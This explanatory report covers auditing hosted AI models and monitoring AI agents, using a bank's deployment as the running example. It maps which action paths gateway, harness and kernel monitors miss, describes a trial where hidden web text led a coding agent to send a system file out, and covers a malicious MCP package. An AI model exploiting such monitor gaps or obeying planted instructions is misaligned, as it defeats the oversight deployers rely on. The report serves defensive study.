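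The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them, and newer closed models often don't.

A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It looks for prompts where the model's two highest-scoring tokens have almost equal scores. The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the highest-scoring token. At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with equal scores each appear half the time. If an update raises one of the scores by just 0.05, that token appears 99% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same update would take it only from 50% to 51%.

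To detect a change, a program first sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. Finding these inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. The program then records how often each answer appears and later checks whether those frequencies have changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and put its cost at about a thirtieth of that of earlier text-only methods. The method requires the customer to be able to set the temperature.

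A provider could defeat any of these tests by recognising the test prompts and using the original model to answer them. The letter "x", sent every hour, would be easy to spot, but the bank's invented applications would be harder to tell from real ones.

### What audits have found on real services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. A failure doesn't prove that the provider cheated, since quantising, watermarking and a badly implemented setting can all cause one. But only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the outputs.

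Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and still found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' confirmation, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 were real or what caused them.

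Only three of the 37 changes involved closed models, including one to xAI's grok-4 and one to gpt-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure. The monitoring found no changes across 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own service. That is mildly reassuring for a bank that buys directly from OpenAI, although the monitoring could have missed small changes because its threshold was high.

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, often for customers in countries that the official providers don't serve. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and they tested 24 endpoints at three of them with a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap. The tool sends a model a few specially written questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In their own trial, it wrongly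 flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. Two that sold GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and two that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like its ordinary chat model. Such swaps can be hard to notice in routine use. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. The real versions of those two models score within two percentage points of each other on a set of difficult science questions, though they differ by 11 points on competition mathematics.

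One result doesn't look like simple substitution. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam where Google's own service scored 84%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish why. A customer who checked only the fingerprint would have accepted all three.

Identity tests can also flag honest providers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged 78% of swaps to a different model and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the model stayed the same and only the reasoning effort changed between minimum and high. A customer who accused a provider of fraud based on such a test could easily be wrong.

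A test of 250 requests will also make it hard to detect a provider that substitutes another model on only a few of them. At a rate of 2%, about five of the responses would come from the substitute. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using reasoning summaries as evidence, where the customer receives them.

### Three faults in Claude, August to September 2025

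Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a model getting worse while its name stayed the same. It describes three overlapping faults, none of which involved a deliberate change of model.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
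| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 | Not given |
| Error in choosing tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3) | Not given |

The longest-lasting fault began when some requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to these servers, and the share of misdirected requests peaked on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were affected much less, and the share of misdirected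 requests on Amazon's cloud peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished about two weeks later.

A wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers caused the corrupted output. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The error in choosing tokens went back to December 2024, when engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that the rewrite had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging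 tools were switched on.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The benchmarks missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still reach the right answer. The results were also noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

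Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read customers' conversations, especially those that customers haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad responses they needed to reproduce the faults. A customer that keeps its own records could have helped by removing personal details from a few bad responses and sending them in.

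Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quoted Anthropic's public notice of the Sonnet 4 faults on September 9, five weeks after the first of them began. According to an earlier notice, also quoted by Willison, the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours.

The bank's own tests would probably not have caught the fault sooner. If the bank had been using Sonnet 4 in early August, about 0.8% of its 300,000 daily steps, or 2,400, would have been affected. Spread evenly, these would have touched about a fifth of the applications. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later requests tended to go there too. The bank would therefore more likely have seen fewer affected applications, with many bad steps in each. A two-sample test with 250 new requests would have included about two affected responses, too few to detect. A test run in the worst hour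 would have included about 40 and might have caught the fault.

The corrupted characters were easier to detect. The bank could have caught many of them with a few lines of code that look for unexpected alphabets anywhere except in applicants' names. Anthropic has since added a similar check to its release process and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Many users had suspected that Anthropic was serving a weaker model to save money. The company replied that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". The postmortem gives a detailed and plausible alternative explanation, but customers cannot check that promise directly.

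### When the program around the model changes

Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026, after six weeks of complaints according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This time the API was unaffected. Three changes to the harness caused the problems, and they also affected customers who built agents with Anthropic's software kit.

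On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users about the change and reversed it on April 7, after many of them complained that the agent had become less intelligent.

On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the program keep clearing it on every later turn, so the agent continued working but lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

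On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction for the model to keep its text short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction on April 20.

If the bank had built its agent on Anthropic's kit, tests that called the model directly would have shown nothing wrong. Running its invented applications through the whole agent might have revealed the change in effort, but only a test that included an idle hour would have caught the March 26 bug. If the agent gets worse while the model's test results hold steady, the bank should check what has changed in the harness.

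## Which of an agent's actions does a monitor miss?

A monitor can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. For every tool call that the bank's own code carries out, the bank's harness records only the request and the result. It can therefore miss actions that the tool's name and arguments don't show, such as starting other programs, opening files or contacting other machines. Coverage is the share of an agent's actions, or of the routes those actions can take, that a monitor observes.

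### Three places to put a monitor

On its own machines, a deployer can monitor an agent from a gateway, the harness or the kernel.

A gateway is a program that passes requests from the harness to the tool servers. It can read each request in full, so for the bank's document check it would read the tool's name, the arguments and the passport image. It misses any traffic that doesn't pass through it. For example, the bank's own code contacts the credit bureau directly, so a gateway for MCP servers would miss all of those queries.

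The harness receives each tool call from the model and dispatches it, meaning it passes the call to the code that will run it. A check at dispatch can inspect both the bureau query and the document check, along with the conversation that led to them. Claude Code's permission rules work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt can't change what they allow. Once a tool is running, though, the harness usually receives only what the tool returns.

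Programs use system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to these calls without changing the agent. A kernel monitor can therefore follow what a tool does after the harness has started it. But its record of the document check might show only that a certain process connected to a certain address. The record wouldn't identify the tool or the applicant, and it would be mixed in with the records of every other program on the machine.

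None of these monitors can see what happens inside the document vendor's servers or the model provider's.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

To measure how much each position covers, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, traced how actions reach their effects in real harnesses. They identified 15 paths, using two AI models to propose and review candidates. They then described eight designs: one with no control, three built around a gateway, three around the harness and one in the kernel.

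The simplest gateway design handles only tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP. The second also blocks direct network connections, and the third does both and sends local tool servers' traffic through the gateway. The harness designs use built-in permission rules, those rules plus a gateway, or a policy engine that checks the values in each tool call.

For every path and design, Toyoda and colleagues worked out whether the design would check the action. This table groups their results by position.

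| Path | Gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool inside the harness whose effect stays in memory | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operations by the harness process itself | No | No | Yes |
| A program that starts and finishes within a tool call | No | Yes | Yes |
| A direct network connection | No, but two designs block it | No | Yes |
| A request through a go-between on the same machine | No | No | Yes |
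| A call to a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A call to a local tool server through pipes | Third design only | Yes | Yes |
| A call to a local tool server through another local channel | Third design only | Yes | Yes |
| A tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| A job handed to a scheduler or similar service | No | No | Depends |
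| A background program that outlives the tool call | No | No | Yes |
| Effects of the model's output without a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| A request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
| A request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

The simplest gateway checks one path for certain, and the third gateway design checks three. The harness designs check five. A monitor in the kernel checks 13, plus scheduled jobs if it watches the right events. Every gateway and harness design misses five paths: the harness process's own operations, local go-betweens, scheduled jobs, persistent background programs and requests from tool servers. Gateways were the largest group when Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products by design.

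They conclude that combining a gateway with harness rules adds detail but no coverage. This is true of the five paths but too strong as a general claim. Depending on the wiring, a gateway might check a tool that itself calls a tool server, yet the table counts this path as missed when the deployment also has harness rules. Blocking direct connections would also close a path that harness rules leave open.

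All 15 paths in the table start at the harness. The bank's web searches run on the model provider's servers, so they aren't in the table, and a monitor with a perfect score on it would still leave them unchecked.

### What the test runs found

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, a measurement framework with two stages. The first examines a control's source code and predicts which paths it can check. The second tests those predictions by setting up a working deployment and running 15 fixed actions through it. No model is involved, so every run repeats the same actions.

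A separate eBPF sensor called Tracee records kernel-level activity. The framework compares this record with the control's own log and sorts each action into one of three main groups. A "checked" action reached the control, which allowed or denied it. A "bypassed" action took effect without reaching the control. A "prevented" action was stopped by something outside the control's policy, such as a network block.

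Before each run, the framework sends one action that the control must refuse. It starts measuring only after the control has refused the action and the refusal appears in the log. Without this step, a control that had started but wasn't yet enforcing its rules would appear to have poor coverage. Deployers could use the same test before giving an agent real work.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, made direct network connections or accessed credentials. The harness designs checked the tool calls but none of the other eight. The simplest gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls, and the second design also prevented the two direct connections, which Tracee confirmed.

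For the kernel design, the team used ActPlane, a program that enforces rules from inside the Linux kernel. It checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message, which fell into a documented gap in ActPlane's coverage. A monitor in the kernel may be able to observe 13 paths, but a particular product detects only the events its developers chose to watch.

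ActPlane and the harness controls missed mostly different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, all but the network message. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining harness controls with kernel monitoring, but didn't run the two together.

The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls through pipes, operations by the harness process itself and direct network connections. The other 11 rows of the table, including every "depends", are based on reasoning about the designs. Most runs used one harness, Pi. A second, OpenClaw, gave the same counts, but the team tried it only with the simplest gateway. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions tested.

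The shares are also a poor guide to how much a control checks in ordinary traffic. If an agent only makes tool calls, a harness control that checked seven of these 15 actions might check everything the agent does. A check can also be wrong. A badly written rule could approve a harmful payment, and guardscope would still count the payment as checked.

### Does the harness check the programs an agent starts?

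The table and the test runs seem inconsistent about subprocesses, the programs that a tool starts. According to the table, harness designs check a program that starts and finishes within a tool call, but in the runs, process launches bypassed those designs every time.

Toyoda and colleagues don't explain this directly. Their list of tested paths leaves out subprocesses, so they appear to have counted the launches as operations by the harness process itself. The table also predicts a miss on that path. If so, the runs agree with the table, but nobody has tested the table's claim that harness designs check subprocesses.

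The paper says that none of the harness's controls check operations by the harness process itself, such as those of Claude Code's built-in file tools. But *claude code permissions sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff, describes permission rules that check those tools before they run.

The disagreement may be about what counts as the action. A permission rule inspects the request to write a file, and the harness then performs the write. For a simple file tool, the request describes the write accurately, so a deployer could reasonably treat the write as covered. A request to run a program can reveal far less. If a tool call starts a program that opens 50 files, a monitor in the harness counts one action and a monitor in the kernel counts at least 51. A coverage figure therefore means little unless it is clear which actions were counted.

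Claude Code's second control for this case is a sandbox that restricts the files and websites shell commands can reach. The operating system applies the same limits to any program those commands start. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A permission rule that denies reading a file covers both the file tools and sandboxed shell commands, because Claude Code includes such rules when it sets up the sandbox, but a sandbox rule against reading the same file doesn't stop the built-in Read tool.

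Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, perhaps because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless an administrator has changed a setting. A company could therefore believe the sandbox was running when it wasn't, which is the kind of mistake guardscope's opening test would catch.

### Seeing more actions but understanding less

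Controls that examine prompts or tool calls can miss a large share of rule violations when agents act through other programs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ActPlane* with 38 rules from software projects, such as running tests before saving changes. For each rule, a coding agent generated three runs that broke it, either directly through a tool call or indirectly through another program. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three controls that examined prompts or tool calls detected 34% to 40%.

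The controls performed about equally on direct violations, so the gap came mainly from indirect ones. ActPlane tracks indirect violations with labels. When a process reads a sensitive file, ActPlane gives the process that file's label. The label passes to any program the process starts and any file it writes. A rule can then stop labelled data from going out over the network, however many programs have handled it.

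This is much better than ActPlane's seven out of 15 in guardscope, but the tests measured different things. Zheng and colleagues chose only rules that a kernel control could in principle enforce, while nearly half of guardscope's actions were tool calls. They also designed the benchmark for their own system. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 runs that obeyed the rules, usually because an AI model had translated a written rule too broadly.

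Many rules depend on information that the kernel doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to AI agents and found 1,361 rules. ActPlane could enforce 607 of them, or 45%, from kernel events. Another 38% depended on what was inside a file, and 17% concerned things like reasoning or writing style. Coding rules often refer to files and commands, which show up in kernel events. The bank's rules concern applicants, consent and credit, so ActPlane could probably enforce a smaller share of them.

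When the bank's agent uploads a passport to the document vendor, a kernel monitor could confirm that the agent sent data there, but a harness check could also show whether the passport belonged to the right applicant.

Sometimes a monitor has to understand several actions together. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to query a database and send email. If it reads customers' personal data and immediately emails someone outside the company, the combination could be a breach even though each action is allowed. Deleting records looks dangerous on its own, but it may be fine if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. Kernel labels can show that customer data left the machine, but a monitor needs the conversation to tell whether the user asked for that.

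*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares what a tracer inside the application and a monitor in the kernel recorded during the same task. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Langfuse, the application tracer, recorded the prompts and model calls but not the later read. The kernel monitor linked all the file operations but did not record the prompts. Cui and colleagues note that Langfuse could have followed the task further if developers had added tracing to every program involved, which is difficult when an agent writes new scripts as it works.

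When a control blocks an action, explaining why also affects what the agent does next. When ActPlane's message identified the broken rule and explained how to comply, the agent then complied after 97.7% of the violations that ActPlane had detected. With only a generic refusal, it complied after 31.4%.

### Joining the model's messages to kernel events

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to build one monitor that shows what an agent's actions mean and also covers them broadly. Their program runs on the deployer's machine, outside the agent, and collects two streams of records.

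The first stream is the conversation with the model. The agent encrypts its messages before they leave the machine, usually with a standard software library. AgentSight attaches an eBPF program to the library's send and receive functions, so it can read outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. It needs no change to the agent's code and no key from the model provider. But it can read replies only as the provider sends them, so a closed model's encrypted reasoning stays encrypted.

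The second stream comes from the kernel and shows which programs start, which files they open and which network connections they make. To limit the volume, AgentSight filters these events inside the kernel, keeping only those from the agent and the programs descended from it.

AgentSight then looks for three signs that a message from the model led to an event. It checks whether the process involved descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's response, and whether details such as a filename or web address appear in both. If a response mentions a script called report.py and a descendant of the agent opens report.py 200 milliseconds later, all three signs suggest a connection. They don't prove it, because two actions can happen close together and involve the same file without one causing the other.

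Finally, a second language model, acting as a security analyst, reads the combined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score. It runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't delay the agent but can't block its actions.

Zheng and colleagues describe three trials. In the first, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and linked the page visit to the later transfer, and the second model judged that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second trial, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. The third trial followed six coding agents working together and showed that they were delaying one another by competing for the same files. The trials show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it misses an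 attack or raises a false alarm.

AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three coding tasks, each run three times with the monitor and three times without. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with similar tasks on different hardware, running each task five times and comparing AgentSight with their own monitor.

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, repeated by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
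|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's average slowdown in the repeat test was also 2.9%. The results for individual tasks are less stable, which isn't surprising with so few runs and a model whose response times vary. In the original code-writing test, the difference was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds. On the bank's six-minute runs, 2.9% would be roughly ten seconds. These percentages cover only running time, not the price of the second model.

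AgentSight follows only the agent's descendant processes, and it links an action to a model's response on the assumption that the action comes soon after. If the agent writes a file and an unrelated system service acts on it an hour later, AgentSight can't connect the two.

AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label and, like ActPlane, passes the label on to programs, files and network connections. Later actions can therefore still be linked to the exchange after the agent has finished. Bao and colleagues used AgentLoupe to trace two delayed actions to the conversations that caused them. They say they haven't measured how often the labels miss a real connection or spread to things the agent didn't influence.

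Cui and colleagues' monitor also labels files and processes but doesn't read the model's messages. It reconstructed the expected chain of events in all 120 runs of their test task. In a separate stress test, its overhead was 0.2% to 3.5%. It keeps file labels in memory, so a restart erases them, and severe memory pressure can too. It doesn't yet track network connections or some kinds of file access.

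### Removing paths the agent doesn't need

A deployer can improve coverage by adding monitors or by removing some of the paths. A coding agent has to run programs and change files, so its harness log will always leave out part of its work. The bank's agent can do its job with its three tools, without a shell, local tool servers or scheduled jobs.

If the bank removes those, nearly everything the agent does on the bank's machines will start with a tool call that the harness can check. The bank can also block every network address except those of the bureau, the vendor, the model provider and its own systems. The block would stop direct connections to other addresses, which the harness's checks would miss. In guardscope's terms, such a connection would be prevented, even though no monitor had judged it.

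A kernel monitor's output would also be easier to interpret on such a machine than on a programmer's laptop, where new programs start constantly and most are harmless. The agent on the bank's server should never start a new program, so a kernel monitor could stop the run as soon as the agent started one, whatever the reason.

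## What can be known about tools that other companies run?

Even if the bank monitored everything on its own machines, it would know about the document vendor's and the model provider's work only from what they send back and what it can learn by testing.

### A call from the bank's own harness

The bank can log the whole request to the document vendor and check it before sending it. It can also log the whole reply, but a verdict such as "genuine" wouldn't show that the vendor had installed new software the night before.

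The bank should check the reply too, because the harness puts it straight into the model's next request. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking its structure first, since a sentence in a field that should contain only true or false may be a planted instruction. They also recommend checking whether the text reads like data or like an order. In one of their examples, an email search returns a message with an instruction to delete a project folder. The harness should also log where it places the reply in the prompt, because a model is more likely to follow instructions near the end.

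A wrong verdict in the right format would pass all these checks. The bank could look for wrong verdicts by submitting passports whose status it already knows. If it submitted 20 a day and the vendor's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the bank would see about one error a day instead of one every five days. It would then know that something had changed, but it couldn't tell from the errors alone what the change was.

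### Calls from the provider's servers

The bank relies on the provider's response to see what happened in the web searches on an applicant's employer. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the response contains each query and, for each result, the page's address, title and when it was last updated. Anthropic encrypts the page's text, so the bank stores it and sends it back without being able to read it, as with encrypted reasoning. The only parts of the text the bank can read are the passages the model cites, up to 150 characters each.

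Suppose the model reads a web page and concludes that the employer closed last year. A reviewer at the bank can open the same address, but the page may have changed since, or the site may show different text to different visitors. If hidden text on the page misled the model, the bank may have its only copy of that text in a block it can't decrypt.

In newer versions of the tool, Claude by default writes and runs code that filters the search results before they enter the conversation, which saves tokens. The response normally includes the searches that the code ran, but a customer can turn this off. A bank that turned it off to shorten its logs would lose its record of those searches. Failed searches are also easy to overlook, because Anthropic reports the error inside a response that counts as a success.

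The bank usually can't stop an individual search. But when Claude requests a search together with one of the bank's own tools, Anthropic holds the search until the bank returns its tool's result, so the bank could prevent the search by ending the run before returning that result.

OpenAI and Google return slightly different records of a search.

| Part of the search | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
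|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | "Usually (but not always)" | Yes | Yes |
| Page addresses | Cited pages; the full list on request | All results | Cited pages |
| Page text | Not in the documented response | Encrypted, except short quotations | Not in the documented response |

A provider can also call a remote MCP server itself. If the bank connected its document vendor this way, requests would go from the provider's servers to the vendor without passing through the bank's gateway. The bank would still get a fuller record than it gets for searches. OpenAI returns the server's list of tools and, for every call, the arguments and the output. Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes similar records. For Google, GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Interactions.MCPServerToolResultContent*, a page about a third-party programming library, lists a call number, the names of the tool and server, and the result. But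 all these records come from the provider, and the bank has no record of its own to compare them with.

The bank also can't block a call unless the provider lets it. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it sends data to a remote server. Each approval covers one call, so the bank's program can inspect the arguments and refuse. Customers can turn approvals off to save time. Anthropic's guide describes no approval step. Customers choose in advance which tools to enable, and Anthropic recommends disabling tools that change data if a person should confirm the change first.

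These calls can also weaken the bank's privacy arrangements. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements don't cover the connector. OpenAI's do, but the server's operator applies its own retention rules to whatever it receives. If a customer has asked OpenAI to keep its data in Europe, that restriction no longer applies once the data goes to the server.

### Companies behind the tool

The company that offers a tool may pass the work to another company. OpenAI warns customers about "aggregators", which host an MCP server for another company's service and forward requests to it. It recommends using the service's own server, such as Stripe's for Stripe payments. With an aggregator, two companies receive the data, but the reply may look the same as if only one had.

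Which company runs a search depends on how the customer reaches the model. AWS answers searches on its Bedrock platform from its own index by default, and no request data leaves AWS to retrieve the results. Gemini can send searches to an outside company, Parallel, and the response lists the queries Gemini sent, according to Parallel's documentation. OpenAI lists some third-party feeds among its sources but labels them "oai-sports", "oai-weather" or "oai-finance", without naming the supplier.

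The bank's document vendor might send passport images to a face-matching company, perhaps in another country. The bank would see the same verdict whether or not this happened, so it would have to learn about that company from the vendor. Whether the vendor must disclose it depends on the law and the vendor's contract with the bank.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool that the bank approves in March might be quite different by October. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes several ways this can happen. An operator can rewrite the description that the model reads, send requests to a different address, or change the code while leaving the description alone. Somebody may also have tampered with other software that the tool depends on. MCP has no built-in check that a tool's definition is still the one a customer reviewed.

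*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often published tools change, using a full copy of the public MCP registry downloaded in August 2026. The copy contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Among servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% did so silently. Another 4.2% moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry identity. MCP never notifies installed clients of such a move.

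Many of these changes are probably ordinary updates, and an operator may simply have moved a server to a cheaper host. Kraishan separately scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for dangerous code. The scanner reported serious weaknesses in 11.14% of them. After checking the scanner's accuracy against 414 hand-labelled findings, Kraishan lowered the estimate to about 7.6%.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed servers over time and also found frequent changes. The latest versions had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and dropped another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

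A bank's commercial vendors may not change as often as these servers do, because registries contain much abandoned or broken software. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 servers drawn at random from a census of 24,135. These were packages that a user installs and runs locally. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages with a client, compared with 66.7% in a hand-picked set, and 37.5% never started. In the random sample, 58.8% of tools lacked the optional safety labels, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set.

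### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, security researchers reported what they called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark sends email for other companies' software, and its official MCP server lets an agent send messages through it. A developer copied the official code, added a line of his own and published the result as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. Koi, which sells software for checking such packages, said the first 15 versions worked properly.

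The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to September 17. The added line blind-copied an address at giftshop.club on every email an agent sent. Koi's scanner flagged the new version because the package's behaviour had changed. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* says Koi published its findings on a Thursday, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, followed early on Friday, September 26. The malicious version was therefore available for eight days before the public warning. The developer didn't answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working, so some emails may have continued to leak after that.

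Koi guessed that 300 organisations were using the package and that it copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The guess is based on 1,500 downloads a week, but Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 in total. Koi also says developers had come to rely on the package. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the developer uploaded it on September 15. If that was the first upload, all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days, and few users can have relied on it for long.

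The agent's own trace would have been little help in finding the leak.

| Record | Would it have revealed the copying? |
|---|---|
| Harness or gateway log | No. The request named only the intended recipients, and the tool reported success. |
| Kernel record of network connections | Probably not. The server contacted Postmark, as it did for every email. |
| List of installed packages | Only after the warning, by showing who had version 1.0.16. |
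| Comparison of the code with the previous version | Yes. It would have shown the added line. |
| Email log that includes blind copies | Yes, from the first message. |

Koi advised users to search their email logs for the address. A company that didn't know the address could still have found the problem by comparing the recipients its agent requested with those in the email log, where every message would have had one extra recipient.

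Users could compare the two versions of the code because the package ran on their own machines. If a vendor made the same change on its own servers, the bank would have no code to compare.

### Matching records and identifying the agent

Within one company, each program can send a trace identifier with its request, and the next program can record its steps under the same identifier. Between companies, the caller has to send the identifier and the other company has to keep it. Anthropic's connector describes a server by its type, address, name and authorisation token, and none of these four fields is meant for a trace identifier. OpenAI's equivalent accepts optional headers, which are short pieces of information sent with a web request. *Class Tool.Mcp*, a programming reference page, says these are for "authentication or other purposes", so a customer could put an identifier there, although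 the tool operator could ignore it.

Without a shared identifier, the bank may not be able to find the vendor's entry for a call from its time alone. If the bank makes one document check per application, it makes one about every nine seconds. If its clock and the vendor's could differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, about seven checks would fall in that 60-second window. The bank could tell them apart only if the vendor's log included something like the applicant's name.

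When the bank's harness calls the vendor's tool, it can add a reference number if the tool has a field for one. When the provider makes the call instead, the model writes the arguments, so the bank would have to instruct the model to copy the number and then check that it had.

Even if the bank and the operator can match their records of a call, they may not know which agent made it. Operators commonly identify callers by a credential such as a key or token. If the bank's onboarding agent, its fraud agent and its clerks all use one key, the credit bureau's log shows only that the bank made a query, so an investigator couldn't tell from the log who had made an improper one.

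*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examines the 204 documented endpoints of Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, as of early 2026. The platform stored keys and other secrets for a whole account, with no separate set for each agent. Customers could request logs from a recent rolling window but couldn't search them or get older ones. Agentverse is only one platform, and it was still under development, with some documented endpoints not yet working. Dey and Viradecha also note that it remains unresolved whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity on another.

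Some servers don't require a credential. Before correction for the scanner's errors, the most common weakness in Kraishan's scan was exposure to the network without authentication, found in 9.57% of servers. Such a server might record the caller's network address, but if the model provider made the call, that address would be the provider's.

The bank can avoid much of this confusion by giving each agent its own token. It should also log which token each request used, because OpenAI doesn't store the token or include it in the response. The log should identify each token by a label, since anyone who read the token itself could use it.

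### What the remedies leave unseen

Pinning a tool means keeping it at the version the bank reviewed. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line, but someone who first installed and pinned 1.0.16 would have kept it. Pinning also blocks security fixes, and the tool's dependencies can still change unless the bank pins them too.

The bank can pin only the description of a tool that runs on a remote server. A beta feature that Anthropic added to its connector in September 2026 records the list of tools each server returns. The customer can copy an approved list into later requests, and Anthropic then stops requesting a new list from the server. The list contains each tool's name, description and argument format, but the operator can still change the tool's code.

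OpenAI reuses a server's list of tools for as long as the list stays in the conversation. Each of the bank's 10,000 daily applications is a new conversation, so the bank would receive 10,000 lists a day. A short program could compare each list with the approved one. If approvals are switched on, it could do this before the first tool call.

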